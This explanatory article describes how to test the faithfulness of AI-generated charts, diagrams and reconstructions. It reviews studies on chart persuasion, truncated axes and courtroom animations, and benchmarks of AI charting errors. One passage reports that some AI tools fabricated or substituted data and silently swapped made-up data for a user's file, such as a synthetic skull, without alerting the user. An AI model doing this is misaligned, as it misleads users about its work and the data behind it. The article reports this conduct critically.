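# Measuring the faithfulness of AI-generated explanatory visuals and reconstructions

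## What it means for a picture to be faithful

AI systems can draw charts, diagrams, infographics and animations, and they can produce convincing pictures of events that nobody filmed. Anthropic announced in *Claude now creates interactive charts, diagrams and visualizations* (2026) that its model Claude builds charts and diagrams inside its chat replies. An explanatory visual conveys facts or shows how something works, while a reconstruction shows an event, person, place or object that was recorded only in part or not at all. Either is faithful when the information it conveys agrees with the facts it should represent, including any gaps or uncertainty in them. Measuring faithfulness means checking that agreement piece by piece, rather than judging whether the picture looks good.

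The example used from here on is invented. A city counts 50 road deaths in 2021, 49 in 2022, 47 in 2023, 46 in 2024 and 44 in 2025. In the middle of 2023, it lowers its speed limit. An official gives these figures to an AI system and asks for a chart that explains the trend.

The five annual totals cannot show whether the new limit saved lives, so anyone who draws a chart that "explains the trend" has to either say so or make up an explanation. Deaths fell by 3 between 2021 and 2023 and by 3 again between 2023 and 2025, a total fall of 12 percent, so the decline began before the new limit and did not speed up after it. If road deaths happen independently, a yearly count near 50 typically varies by about 7 (the square root of 50) through chance alone, which is more than the entire fall. Perhaps the limit did save lives, and deaths would otherwise have risen.

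### Three links that can break

The accuracy of a reader's belief about the city's streets depends on how well the data describe the streets, how well the picture shows the data, and how well the reader understands the picture. Any one of these can go wrong even when the other two are right.

The link from the world to the data depends on how things are counted and whether the count is complete. Somebody had to decide whether a cyclist who dies in hospital five weeks after a crash counts as a road death, and the 2025 total may still be provisional. *Surfacing Visualization Mirages* (McNutt, Kindlmann and Correll, 2020) gives an example from a real table of national statistics. The world's total energy use appears to drop sharply in 2012, but only because far fewer countries have an entry for that year. The average across countries appears to shoot up, because the only countries with 2012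 figures belong to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries with high energy use in every year. Both charts plot their numbers correctly, but neither shows how the world's energy use changed in 2012. An AI system that collects its own numbers from long documents can introduce further errors at this link, and *DEEPCHART* (Tang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can see such errors in the finished chart.

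The link from the data to the picture depends on the encoding, the rule that turns a value into something visible, such as the height of a bar. Mackinlay (1986), in *Automating the Design of Graphical Presentations of Relational Information*, needed a standard in order to build a tool that would design charts automatically. As ACM SIGGRAPH's *The expressiveness & effectiveness criteria* summarizes it, a visualization is expressive if it encodes all the relevant information and only that information.

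The "only" half is easy to forget. Suppose the AI system joins the city's five annual totals with a smooth curve that bends downwards in mid-2023. The curve shows a value for every month, although the city supplied one number a year, and it has a turning point exactly where the official hoped to find one. The 2023 total of 47 covers half a year under each limit, and nobody can split it between the two from these figures.

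Kindlmann and Scheidegger worked out a more mechanical standard, which *Semantic Validity vs. Graphical Arrangement in Visualization Grammars* (2026) sums up as a match between mathematical structure in the data and in what people perceive. *Measures in Visualization Space* (2019) lists the standard's principles. Changing the data should change the picture, noticeably if the change is significant, but changing how the computer stores the data should not. These principles can serve as tests. Changing 44 to 24 should visibly shrink the last bar, and listing the years in reverse order in the file should not move anything.

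Software can break this link while doing exactly what its specification requires, which is why *Towards Faithful Graph Visualizations* (2017) separates faithfulness from correctness. For example, a plotting program set to start its vertical axis at 40 will do so without a bug. The bar for 2025 will then be 40 percent as tall as the bar for 2021, though the city had 88 percent as many deaths.

The remaining link is from the picture to the viewer's belief. Suppose the five bars are drawn from zero with the right numbers, and a dashed line in mid-2023 is labelled "New speed limit". Every mark is accurate, but some readers will still conclude that the limit caused the fall. McNutt and colleagues count assumptions of causality among the errors of reading. They also allow that even a faithful presentation of reliable data can mislead, for example when an earlier chart has already fixed a different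 view in the reader's mind. Inspecting the file can't show what readers conclude, so evaluators have to ask them.

### Faithful, plausible, persuasive

A picture is plausible if it looks right to someone who does not have the facts to hand. It is persuasive to the extent that it changes viewers' beliefs or attitudes, whether or not it is accurate. People easily mistake either quality for faithfulness, so it helps to see how the three differ.

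Two pictures could answer the official's request. The first is a plain bar chart that starts at zero, with a note underneath giving the date of the new limit and explaining that these totals cannot separate its effect from chance or from a decline already under way. The second is an attractive infographic with correct numbers above the bars, but its axis starts at 40, and an arrow runs from a speed-limit sign at the top down along the shrinking bars.

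The infographic is plausible, since few people would doubt it without seeing the table. It may also persuade more people than the plain chart, though experiments would have to test that. But it is unfaithful in two ways. Its bars make the fall look larger than it was, and its arrow indicates a cause that the figures do not support. The plain chart is faithful, but it may not persuade anyone, and a resident who is sure that the roads are getting deadlier might even find it implausible.

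The dashed line on the accurate chart is a borderline case. A title reading "Speed limit cuts deaths" is plainly an assertion, but it is debatable whether a bare date marker is one, especially when somebody requested the chart as an explanation. A tester should decide how to treat such cases before looking at any results.

McNutt and colleagues have a name for charts like the infographic. A mirage is a visualization that seems, on a cursory reading, to support some message, when a closer look at the chart, the data or the analysis would undo that support or cast serious doubt on it. They exclude charts with obvious glitches, because readers notice those and grow suspicious. So the errors that ought to worry a tester most are the ones that leave plausibility intact, and hunting for signs of bad workmanship will not find them. Plausibility is cheap by now. In *TypedInk* (2026), a paper on AI-drawn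 scientific figures, two image-reading models that served as raters took generated stills for laboratory photographs in every trial. (Those raters were not people, who might do better or worse.)

### Pictures from programs and pictures from pixels

Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Provenance*, distinguish two ways in which AI systems make visuals. A model can write a program, or a text description of shapes, which ordinary software then turns into a picture, called here a code-drawn visual. Alternatively, an image generator can produce the pixels directly from a prompt. The same assistant may offer both methods, so a checker can't tell how a picture was made just by knowing which assistant returned it. A single lesson can also combine a generated background, a plotted curve and labels that a person added, and then each part needs its own check.

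A code-drawn version of the road-deaths chart contains the values 50, 49, 47, 46 and 44, or loads them from a file. A checker can compare them with the city's table, change one and run the program again. A generated version consists of colored pixels. The prompt may have contained the five numbers, but no rule tied the height of the bars to them, so the checker has to measure the bars.

This advantage lasts only as long as somebody keeps the source. Anthropic lets users download Claude's visuals as SVG or HTML files, which are text that a checker can read, or copy them as a static image, which leaves the checker with only pixels. A checker can't always work backwards from a picture to its data. *What You See Is What You Get* (2026) gives the example of a boxplot, which summarizes many measurements in a few lines. Nobody can recover the individual measurements from the drawing.

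The two routes also fail differently. A program may not run, but that failure is obvious because it produces an error message instead of a picture. *Math-Vision Diagrams* (2026) had models redraw mathematical diagrams. Google's image generators, Nano Banana 2 and Nano Banana Pro, returned a picture at least 99.6 percent of the time, while success rates for the code-writing models ranged from 71 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 93 percent for DeepSeek R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro still led on precision, measured by the overlap between the edges it drew and the edges in the original. It scored 0.095, against 0.077 to 0.079 for the image generators, which is a modest lead because all of these scores are poor on a scale where 1 is perfect.

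A program that runs but draws the wrong thing is worse than one that fails to run. *ChartJudgeBench* (2026) documents many charts with faulty data or layout from programs that ran without errors, written by models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Models also sometimes invent the data. *Raiven* (2026) gave three general-purpose models 100 requests, each with a real dataset. Claude Opus 4.6 fabricated or substituted data in 4 percent of its outputs, and ChatGPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 2 percent. Seven visualization experts then tried AI tools they chose themselves. Several of the tools could not read a file of three-dimensional image data and substituted made-up data without alerting the user. One expert worked for over 20 minutes before noticing, and another got a synthetic skull instead of the one in the file.

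Raiven's developers graded the benchmark themselves, and their system was competing with the others, though made-up data is probably among the easier faults to grade fairly. In Raiven, the model writes a short, readable specification, and a fixed compiler that the model cannot change handles the data. Raiven never invented data in the benchmark, but it did sort a series of time steps alphabetically, putting t10 before t2, so a chart can contain every real value and still show them in the wrong order.

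Image generators rarely make errors that people notice. *PaperBanana* (Zhu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) compared plots drawn with code written by Gemini 3 Pro and plots generated as pixels by Nano Banana Pro, within the same figure-drawing system. The pixel-generated plots were more readable and better looking, but less faithful. Sparse plots came out well, while dense ones contained invented numbers and repeated elements. *ShowTable* (Liu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes wrong bar heights and misaligned axis labels, and *ChartGalaxy++* (Li, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) reports that leading generators still struggle to represent data faithfully. The city's chart is sparse, with only five bars, so a current generator might well get it right, but the checker would still have to measure it.

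Correcting errors also works differently in the two kinds of picture. One can correct a bar in a code-drawn chart by changing a number, but in a generated picture one has to ask a model to repaint part of the image. *Beyond Plausibility* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven image editors on 1,740 small changes to 153 graphics, charts, web pages and slides. Making each change in the source code gave an exact picture of the right answer, and the editors had to make the same change from the original picture, without the code. The best editor, GPT-Image-2, scored 47 out of 100 on a combined measure of whether the requested change happened, whether everything else stayed intact, and whether the change had the right place and size.

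### What counts as "the facts"

Checking a visual requires reference facts, a written list of the values, relations, events and unknowns that the visual has to match. *Representational Fidelity in Didactic Visualization* (2026) ties fidelity to a referent, which is the entity, process or system that the visual depicts. The contents of the list therefore depend on the referent.

For a chart, the facts are the values with their units, dates and categories, and anything computed from them, such as the 12 percent fall. They also include the fact that the speed limit's effect is unknown.

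A diagram may contain no numbers. Suppose the official also wants one showing how a lower limit could prevent deaths, through slower traffic, shorter stopping distances and weaker impacts. The diagram has to get right which parts exist, which of them connect, and in which direction. Reversing one arrow would make the diagram wrong, even if every label were spelled correctly. Zhu and colleagues check diagrams of research methods against the text that describes the method and the caption that sets the figure's purpose.

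An animation adds order, timing and motion. Gao and colleagues give the example of a ball in a teaching video, which must reach its target on time while the caption correctly describes its motion. In a video about the speed limit, the equivalent would be a braking car. Doubling a car's speed roughly quadruples its braking distance, but an animation in which the distance only doubles would look fine to most people.

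Reconstructions are the hardest case. Somebody might build a 3D scene of one of the 44 deaths in 2025 from skid marks and a single witness's account. The facts are then the evidence, whatever follows from it, and a list of what nobody recorded. Realistic pictures tend to fill in missing details that text could leave out. If no one knows what color the traffic light was, the scene still has to give the light a color, hide it, or mark it as unknown.

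Once the facts are written down, a person or an automated judge must compare the visual with them. An automated judge is a model that can read images and decides whether a visual meets a stated requirement. The requirement is often written as an atomic question, which is a yes/no question about one checkable feature, such as "Does the bar for 2024 carry the label 46?" In *IGENBENCH*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 5,259 such questions for 600 infographic requests and scored any ambiguous case as a failure.

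## What experiments show about the persuasive force of charts and animations

Experiments give good reason not to judge a picture's faithfulness by whether it convinces people, even though that is faster than checking the picture against a list of facts. Researchers have studied how charts and the animations that lawyers show to juries persuade people since the 1990s. Their results differ on how strongly visuals persuade, but the case against using persuasion as a test comes from several experiments that kept the facts fixed and changed only the picture.

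### Charts against tables and text

Pandey and colleagues (2014) compared charts with tables of the same numbers. Fratamico (2014) describes the procedure in *The Persuasive Power of Data Visualization*, a set of seminar slides named after the paper. The 720 participants were US residents working on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They rated how much they agreed with a claim about violent video games, corporate income tax or prison. Then they read evidence for the claim, with the statistics in either charts or tables, and rated their agreement again.

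Charts were more persuasive than tables among people who had no strong view beforehand, by about 8 percent according to Fratamico. People who began firmly opposed seemed to respond better to tables, and nobody has a settled explanation for that. People whose views did not change said that they distrusted the data, found it too complex, held to their core beliefs, or had agreed from the start.

Participants had to judge the claim that violent video games do not contribute to youth violence. One exhibit showed game sales quadrupling between 1995 and 2008 while juvenile crime fell. Another compared the United States with Japan, where people bought more games per head and juveniles committed fewer murders. Those numbers may well be right, but they can't establish that games are harmless, just as the city's five totals can't establish that the speed limit saved lives. The experiment counted participants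 who accepted the claim on this evidence as persuaded and had no way to count them as mistaken. In *Can Data Visualizations Change Minds?*, Markant, Rogha and colleagues make the related criticism that Pandey and colleagues measured attitudes without asking what people had learned from the data.

Nyhan and Reifler (2017), in *The roles of information deficits and identity threat*, asked about matters of fact instead. One of their experiments, which the World Economic Forum's *Charts change hearts and minds better than words do* (2018) recounts, dates from 2008 and had a sample of 1,000. It asked whether insurgent attacks in Iraq fell after the US government sent more troops. They had fallen, but opponents of the war tended to think that the extra troops had made little difference or had made things worse. People who saw a chart of the attacks held fewer false beliefs than people who saw no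 chart. Another of their experiments, on global temperatures, compared a graph with an equivalent text, and the graph reduced false beliefs more. In both cases persuasion and accuracy went together, but only because the experimenters had chosen accurate charts. (Whether the troops caused the fall is a separate question, and a chart of attacks cannot settle it.)

### The trivial graph

Tal and Wansink (2014) claimed that a chart persuades people even when it tells them nothing new. They described a drug trial to about 60 people. Hot Air's *A persuasive chart showing how persuasive charts are* (2014) reports that 87 percent of the trial's control group and 47 percent of those who took the drug had the illness. Of the participants who read only the text, 68 percent believed that the drug reduced illness, compared with 97 percent of those who also saw a two-bar chart of the same percentages.

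Tal and Wansink proposed that charts persuade because they look scientific, and people trust whatever looks scientific. Mic's *Want to Change Someone's Mind?* told readers to "just show them a random chart", but the chart in the experiment showed the result of the trial.

According to the description, the drug cut illness by 40 percentage points, so the people who believed in it had drawn the sensible conclusion. The chart may have simply impressed them, or it may have helped them notice the drop from 87 to 47 percent. Either would raise belief, so a single question about belief cannot distinguish between them.

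In *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, Dragicevic and Jansen (2017) ran four replications on two crowdsourcing platforms, with 623 people in all, and measured belief in the drug's effect separately from understanding of it. The text with the chart was no more persuasive than the text alone, and in some of the experiments it was less so. The chart seemed to improve understanding, though probably by very little. Dragicevic and Jansen acknowledge that the original effect may exist under conditions they did not reproduce.

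FORRT's *Blinded with science*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the original study and records it as "failed". That attempt is Dragicevic and Jansen's own, so the entry adds no new evidence. About three years after the original paper was published, Discover's *Three Years Later, Coauthor of "Blinded with Science" Paper* reported that journals had retracted several of Wansink's papers for problems such as duplicated material or unreliable data, but not this one. A fair reading is that nobody should rely on the 29-point jump. If a tester hears that "any chart makes a claim more believable", the idea probably comes, loosely, from this one small experiment.

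*Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* reviews research on "truthiness", the tendency to judge a statement true more often when a picture accompanies it, even if the picture has no bearing on whether the statement is true. Newman and colleagues showed people trivia such as the claim that macadamia nuts belong to the same evolutionary family as peaches. People were more likely to accept the claim when it appeared with a photograph of macadamia nuts, which gives no information about their ancestry. Other researchers have replicated this effect several times. An earlier experiment had suggested that pictures of brains make articles about neuroscience more convincing, but a large replication found little or no sign of this. Decorative pictures can therefore make a claim somewhat more believable, but not every kind of scientific-looking picture does.

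### Beliefs move more easily than attitudes

Persuasion can change a person's beliefs or attitudes, and one can change without the other. Psychologists use "belief" here to mean agreement with a particular claim, for example that states with more vaccination had fewer deaths from COVID-19. An attitude is an overall evaluation, such as being for or against vaccination.

Markant, Rogha and colleagues (2023), in *When do data visualizations persuade?*, measured both beliefs about correlations and attitudes in one preregistered experiment. They recruited 412 people online and analyzed the 331 who finished. Each participant saw twelve scatterplots of real data about US states, six on COVID-19 vaccination and six on labor union membership. Before and after seeing each plot, participants tilted a line on the screen to show what they thought the correlation was, and widened a cone around it to show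 how unsure they were. They also marked their attitude on a scale from "Extremely against" to "Extremely in favor" before and after each set of six plots.

Beliefs moved toward the data, but attitudes hardly changed, except that people became somewhat less certain of their attitudes to vaccination. Strong prior attitudes also limited how far beliefs moved. People who firmly opposed vaccination shifted their lines but ended up further from the true correlations than everyone else. On unions, which most people cared less about, supporters and opponents updated their beliefs by similar amounts.

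Some participants also saw the uncertainty in each correlation, shown as a spread of gray lines or as an animation that flicked between plausible lines. These displays seem to have made people more resistant to data that contradicted their views. This is a problem for using persuasion to measure faithfulness, because a faithful visual has to show uncertainty even if doing so makes it less persuasive.

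The experiment's participants leaned liberal and mostly favored vaccination, so firm opponents were only a minority. The plots also came with sources and neutral explanations but no argument, and Markant and colleagues suspect that a more pointed presentation might have shifted attitudes. *Attitudinal Effects of Data Visualizations and Illustrations in Data Stories (2024)*, which compared versions of a long news article about the water crisis, gives some support to that suspicion. The version with only data visualizations significantly changed readers' attitudes, and it stirred stronger emotions than the version with only illustrations. But the study covered a single topic, and a story gives readers more to react to than a scatterplot does.

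Even when a chart moves readers' beliefs toward the data, they may not understand the subject better. One of the plots correctly showed that states with higher vaccination rates had higher infection rates. Markant and colleagues note that a reader might take this correlation as support for opposing vaccination. Someone could therefore learn the correlation exactly and still come away with a worse idea of what vaccines do.

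### What makes a chart look credible

Viewers' trust would be at least a rough guide to a chart's faithfulness if they could recognize a faithful chart by looking at it. In *Visualizing Trust*, Song, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested what affects that trust. They took eight published infographics, four in a cartoon style with hand-drawn lettering and four with realistic images as bars, and made a plain bar chart of each with the same data and layout. A group of 148 US residents rated the credibility of each chart's message from 1 to 7 and chose between the versions.

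Plain charts received an average rating of 5.04, charts with realistic images 4.88 and cartoon-style charts 3.76. When participants had to choose, the odds of picking the plain chart over the cartoon were about 15 to 1, with a wide 95 percent interval of 6 to 40. Participants showed no significant preference between plain charts and charts with realistic images. Skill at reading charts made no detectable difference to the ratings.

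A follow-up with 160 people varied one feature at a time. Color raised credibility compared with gray, while hand-drawn lettering and cartoon bars lowered it. Realistic bars raised credibility according to the paper's summary but lowered it according to the labels on its opening figure, so that result can't be relied on until the discrepancy is resolved.

The participants' written comments are more revealing than the scores. Nineteen participants praised the plain charts for representing the data faithfully, although they had no table to check the charts against and the decorated charts showed exactly the same data. Others trusted a decorated chart because it seemed to have taken more effort, and one reasoned that somebody must have been paid to make it look so good. A polished look gives very little reason to trust an infographic now that an image generator can produce one from a sentence,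 whatever it indicated when a designer had to spend a day on the work.

Song and colleagues tested only bar charts, and they asked about credibility without checking what people went on to believe. Still, people rated the cartoon version more than a point lower on a seven-point scale, even though the numbers were the same. For the official's two pictures, this suggests that a plain style might make people trust the accurate chart somewhat more, but it would do the same for a plain chart with an axis that starts at 40.

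### Distorted charts

The experiments so far mostly used charts that showed their data properly. In 2015, Pandey and colleagues went on to test four common distortions: an axis that does not start at zero, areas used to represent quantities, a stretched or squashed line chart, and an upside-down axis. An upside-down axis can reverse the message, while the others make a difference look larger or smaller than it should. A student commentary that shares the paper's title, *How Deceptive Are Deceptive Visualizations?*, reports that stretching the line chart had the largest effect, and suggests that readers find this distortion the hardest to correct for mentally. A checker reading values off a stretched chart would find no errors, because every point still sits at the right value on the axis.

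Correll, Bertini and Franconeri (2019), in *Truncating the Y-Axis*, studied axes that do not start at zero in much more detail than Pandey and colleagues, who had used single pairs of charts, one undistorted and one distorted. They showed each participant dozens of charts, with axes starting at 0, 25 or 50 percent, and asked how large or how fast the change was on a five-point scale. In their first experiment, with 40 people, the higher the axis started, the more severe the change seemed. Starting at 25 percent rather than 0 added 0.36 points to the rating. The exaggeration was about the same for line charts and bar charts, although many guides to chart design permit a truncated axis on line charts but not on bar charts.

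A second experiment, with 32 people, tested two ways of warning the reader. One put a visible break in the axis and bars, and the other faded the bars out at the bottom. Neither reliably reduced the exaggeration, but the comparison was right at the usual significance threshold (p = 0.05), so a small benefit remains possible.

The third experiment tested whether people were simply ignoring the numbers on the axis. It had 25 people type in the values of the first and last bars before they rated each change. Their errors about the size of the change were no greater when more of the axis was cut off, yet they still rated the change as more severe when the chart magnified it. Correll and colleagues conclude that people judge the size of an effect by eye rather than by arithmetic. Twenty-five people is a small sample for showing that errors did not grow, but the higher severity ratings appeared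 in all three experiments.

An infographic can therefore mislead even when the numbers above its bars are correct. A reader may know that deaths went from 50 to 44 and still feel that they plunged, because the last bar is 40 percent as tall as the first. A test whose only question is "How many people died in 2025?" would not detect this false impression.

Correll and colleagues themselves argue that a longer axis is not automatically more faithful, since no fact determines how severe a 12 percent fall ought to feel. They give the example of a global temperature chart whose axis starts at zero degrees Fahrenheit, which flattens decades of warming into a nearly level line. They also cite work by Witt, who found that people classified the size of effects most accurately when the axis covered about 1.5 standard deviations of the data. They therefore reject any simple division of charts into honest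 and dishonest. Their ratings show that the designer controls the impression, but deciding whether that impression is wrong requires information from outside the chart, such as the knowledge that yearly counts near 50 vary by about 7 anyway.

*Misleading graphs in context: Less misleading than expected* (Driessen, Vos and colleagues, 2022) seems at first to contradict the evidence above. The researchers told 247 American adults that the Bluebeak, an invented bird, was either endangered in Denmark or an invader damaging the local ecosystem. Everyone saw a line chart of the bird's rising numbers, with an axis that either started at zero or was cut. Participants rated the situation from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good) and estimated the percentage increase. The paper's summary reports that the cut axis had no significant effect on either answer.

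People who saw the full axis put the increase at about 19 percent on average, while those who saw the cut axis put it at about 29 percent. (The paper gives the true figure as roughly 16 percent in one place and 19.4 percent in another.) In a simple comparison, the cut axis raised estimates by 9.12 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 5.86 to 12.39. The effect stopped being statistically significant only when Driessen and colleagues added graph literacy to their model and let the effect of the axis vary with it.

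In a model of that form, the number reported for the axis estimates the effect on a person with a literacy score of zero, not the average effect. The average scores in the four groups were between 1.65 and 1.80. The estimated effect is 5.68 points at a score of zero and rises by 1.96 for each point of literacy. For someone with a score of 1.73, that comes to 5.68 + 1.96 × 1.73, or about 9.1 points, which is almost exactly the effect in the simple comparison. The distortion was still there, but the model had split it between two terms, neither of which was significant alone.

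The paper's conclusion is better supported for opinions. The story about the bird shifted ratings by 1.86 points, while the truncated axis shifted them by about 0.25. People were glad that an endangered bird was recovering and sorry that an invader was spreading, however steep the line looked. An experimenter who asked only for opinions would therefore have found this chart nearly harmless, although it had inflated people's estimates by half.

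### Animation before mock jurors

Lawyers have used computer animations in court for decades, usually to show jurors someone's version of an event that no camera recorded. Few experiments have tested the effect of these animations, according to The Psychologist, a British magazine, which describes an early one by Kassin and Dunn (1997). Mock jurors had to decide whether a man had fallen from a building by accident or had jumped. The physical evidence was the distance between the body and the building, which was 5 to 10 feet for some participants, which fits a fall, and 20 to 25 feet for others, which fits a jump.

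Some of the mock jurors heard only testimony, while others also watched an animation. When the animation showed the event neutrally and in line with the physical evidence, jurors' judgments followed that evidence more closely than they did after testimony alone. When each side used animation to show its own theory, jurors' judgments went against the physical evidence more often.

Unlike most of the chart experiments, this design includes a fact that stays the same whatever the picture shows. Kassin and Dunn could use the distance to score whether a judgment got better or worse, as well as whether it changed. But the design covers only one scenario, and mock jurors do not deliberate for days or face the consequences of a verdict.

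Animation does not always persuade, either. Dunn, Salovey and Feigenson (2006), in *The Jury Persuaded (and Not)*, found that it swayed mock jurors in a case about a plane crash but not in one about a car accident. This may be because most people can picture a car accident without help, while few can picture the last seconds of a flight.

Roese and colleagues (2006), in *The Propensity Effect*, studied hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know how something ended to overestimate how predictable it was. The bias matters in court because jurors often have to decide whether a driver should have seen an accident coming when they already know it happened. Participants judged traffic accidents from computer animations or from text with diagrams, and the animations more than doubled the bias. People who watched an animation that stopped just short of the crash could also be surer that a crash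 was coming than people who had seen the ending. Motion along a path seems to make the outcome look inevitable. The University of Illinois News Bureau's *Computer animations used in court colored by bias, researchers say* quotes Roese as concluding that animation makes jurors more punitive.

Playback speed alone can change how viewers judge an act. *Slow Motion Increases Perceived Intent* (Caruso et al., 2016) tested this with surveillance video of a killing and broadcasts of violent tackles in American football. In four experiments with 1,610 people, those who saw an act in slow motion judged it more intentional than those who saw it at normal speed. This was partly because the person on screen seemed to have had more time to think, even when viewers knew how many seconds had really passed. In four more experiments with 2,737 people, showing viewers both speeds reduced the effect but did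 not remove it.

Every frame of that footage was authentic, so a checker who compared the slow version with the original frame by frame would have passed it. The problem is worse for a reconstruction of one of the city's 44 deaths in 2025, because there is no original to play at normal speed and whoever makes the scene chooses how long the driver appears to have had to brake.

### What conviction says about accuracy

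The evidence that visuals are strongly persuasive in general is weak. The most quoted result did not replicate, the advantage of charts over tables was modest and depended on the reader, and firm attitudes mostly did not change. The evidence for narrower effects is stronger. A visual can change what people believe about a specific quantity or event, especially when they have no settled view, and it can change how big, fast or deliberate something seems.

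None of those narrower findings makes persuasion a measure of faithfulness. Suppose a resident thinks that road deaths fell by 5 percent, when they fell by 12. If the plain chart corrects her, her belief moves by 7 points and her error disappears. If the infographic, with its shrinking bars, leaves her thinking that deaths fell by 30 percent, her belief moves by 25 points and her error grows from 7 points to 18. An experimenter who recorded only how far her belief moved would rank the infographic far above the chart.

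The absence of an effect is just as hard to interpret. Even a good chart will not change the answers of residents who already knew the figure, distrust the city, or gave up on the chart halfway through. And the Bluebeak chart barely changed people's opinions while distorting their estimates.

None of these experiments used visuals made by AI. The results on axes and playback speed should still apply, since a bar chart whose axis starts at 40 looks the same whether a person or a model drew it. It is less certain that the results on credibility apply. People might trust a chart less once they learn that AI made it, or they might still take polish as a sign of care.

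A persuasive effect shows that viewers took something from the picture and that it mattered to them. This helps in deciding which visuals to check most carefully. If an animation can change a verdict, an error in it can too, and the animation therefore deserves a more thorough check than a chart that viewers will soon forget. But the check has to compare the picture with the facts, because the size of the effect doesn't show whether the car in the animation was going at the right speed.

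## Listing the facts the visual must match

The tester should list all the reference facts before looking at the visual. Someone who starts from the visual tends to check only what it shows, such as the height of the bar for 2024, and so misses anything the designer left out. The tester may also start to make allowances, for example by dismissing an arrow from a speed-limit sign to the shrinking bars as decoration.

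The purpose of the visual goes at the top of the list, because it determines which facts matter. For the official's chart, the purpose might be "to help residents understand why road deaths changed between 2021 and 2025". The list could then look like this:

| Kind | Entry | Source | Must it appear? | Severity of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source value | Deaths: 50 (2021), 49 (2022), 47 (2023), 46 (2024), 44 (2025) | City's annual table | Yes | Critical |
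| Source value | The lower speed limit began in mid-2023 | City's order | Yes | Critical |
| Derived value | Deaths fell by 12 percent | (50 − 44) ÷ 50 | No | Critical |
| Derived value | A yearly count near 50 typically varies by about 7 through chance | Square root of 50, if deaths happen independently | No | Minor |
| Relation | Deaths fell by 3 before 2023 and by 3 after it | 50 − 47 and 47 − 44 | Yes | Critical |
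| Unknown | The number of deaths there would have been under the old limit | No data exist | Yes, as unknown | Critical |
| Unknown | How the 47 deaths in 2023 divide between the two limits | The table has only annual totals | No | Critical |
| Unknown | Whether the 2025 total is final | Ask the city's statisticians | Yes, in a note | Minor |
| Unsupported claim | The new limit caused the fall | Nothing above supports it | Must not appear | Critical |

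The source column lets a second person repeat the check. Some entries need not appear in the chart, but the chart must not contradict them. For example, a chart can pass without labeling the 12 percent fall, but not if it labels the fall "down 20 percent."

An error is critical if it could change a resident's answer to the question the chart is about. One critical error fails the chart, however accurate the rest of it is. Without severities, a tester would probably report the share of correct entries, and a chart that got everything right except the cause of the fall would score 8 out of 9. The same problem can arise with plotted points. *MM-ReportBench* (Lin and Tang, 2026), a test of AI-written reports with charts, fails a chart when more than 5 percent of its points are off by more than a small tolerance. A chart with 100 points could pass with five wrong values, even if one of them was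 the latest figure, which people will quote.

Part of Lin and Tang's method for preparing reference facts is worth copying. For each of 386 tasks, annotators wrote roughly five to ten short factual statements and checked every number by querying the original table. A separate team removed statements that were trivial or unsupported by the tables. But the annotators worked from AI-written drafts, which had been selected by scoring that rewarded causal reasoning. Given the city's five totals, such scoring would tend to favor a draft claiming that the speed limit saved lives. A tester who has an AI system draft the list should personally write the entries for unknowns and unsupported claims.

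Once checking begins, the list can also serve as a log. *Do the Numbers Match the Plot?* (2026) recommends recording, for every important conclusion, the quantity computed, the chart consulted, the feature observed in it and the result of the check.

### Errors that do not show in the finished picture

Sources matter most when the AI system finds its own numbers. If the official gives it the city's 200-page annual report instead of the five totals, it might take one figure from the column for serious injuries and draw a neat bar at the wrong height.

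Tang and colleagues built their benchmark DEEPCHART (August 2026) to expose such errors. Its 1,482 tasks are based on scientific papers, companies' annual filings and reports on startup markets. Each task has three stages. In the extracting stage, the model finds the source values in the documents. In the reasoning stage, it computes the quantities to plot, such as ratios or yearly changes. In the visualizing stage, it writes a program that draws the chart. The model has to save its source values and computed values in a file before drawing the chart, so each stage gets its own score.

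The scores for source values and computed values are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1. They fall when a model misses numbers in the reference or adds numbers that are not in it. The chart score is the share of yes/no questions about the chart that an automated judge answers yes.

On the startup-market reports, which average 218 pages of text, tables and pictures, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.74 for the finished chart, 0.45 for the computed values and only 0.20 for the source values. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 0.70, 0.28 and 0.18. In contrast, when eight models received only the relevant data from scientific papers, they averaged 0.69 for source values and 0.24 for computed values. With company filings, the models averaged 0.39 for source values when they saw only the relevant tables and 0.17 when they had to search the complete filings. Tang and colleagues ran only 50 tasks with complete filings.

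The scores do not establish that four fifths of the numbers in Gemini's charts were wrong. Gemini did better on computed values than on the source values behind them, and wrong inputs rarely give right results. It may have used some source values without saving them in the file, or some computed values may have matched by accident. A number must also be within 0.01 percent of the reference to count as a match, so 12.3 does not match 12.34. Tang and colleagues set models to low reasoning effort where they could, and supplied the report pages as shrunken images, which may have made small print hard to read.

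The matching also ignores labels, which makes it too lenient. A model that extracted the city's five totals in reverse order, with 44 deaths in 2021 and 50 in 2025, would get a perfect score for source values, although its chart would show deaths rising. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and rely on the questions about the finished chart to catch such mix-ups. Those questions would probably catch a reversed trend. But the data questions are meant to cover trends, order and grouping rather than exact values, so a chart with wrong numbers in the right order could pass them all. Part of the gap between 0.74 and 0.20 therefore comes from the design of the scores. A person looking at the picture alone can also judge mostly trends and order, so a tester needs the list of facts.

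Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced the models in this test. Newer work suggests that the problem remains, though it does not repeat the test on the newest models. In *Faithful Chart Generation for Multimodal Deep Research*, Yue, Guo and colleagues (2026) audited charts in reports that AI systems had researched on the web. They checked each number separately and counted it as correct only if its value, measure, unit, subject and period all matched. For OpenAI Deep Research, one of these systems, 60.7 percent of the numbers agreed with the source supplied for the chart and 10.9 percent conflicted with it. The researchers then searched the web for evidence on the rest, but found none either way for 21.5 percent of all the numbers.

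Yue and colleagues' own system did better in this audit, with 82.7 percent of its numbers matching the supplied source. But when three people compared the two systems' reports on 20 topics, they preferred its numerical fidelity on 35 percent of topics, preferred OpenAI's on 25 percent and called the rest ties. This is a small sample, but the result is what one would expect if readers have trouble noticing this kind of error.

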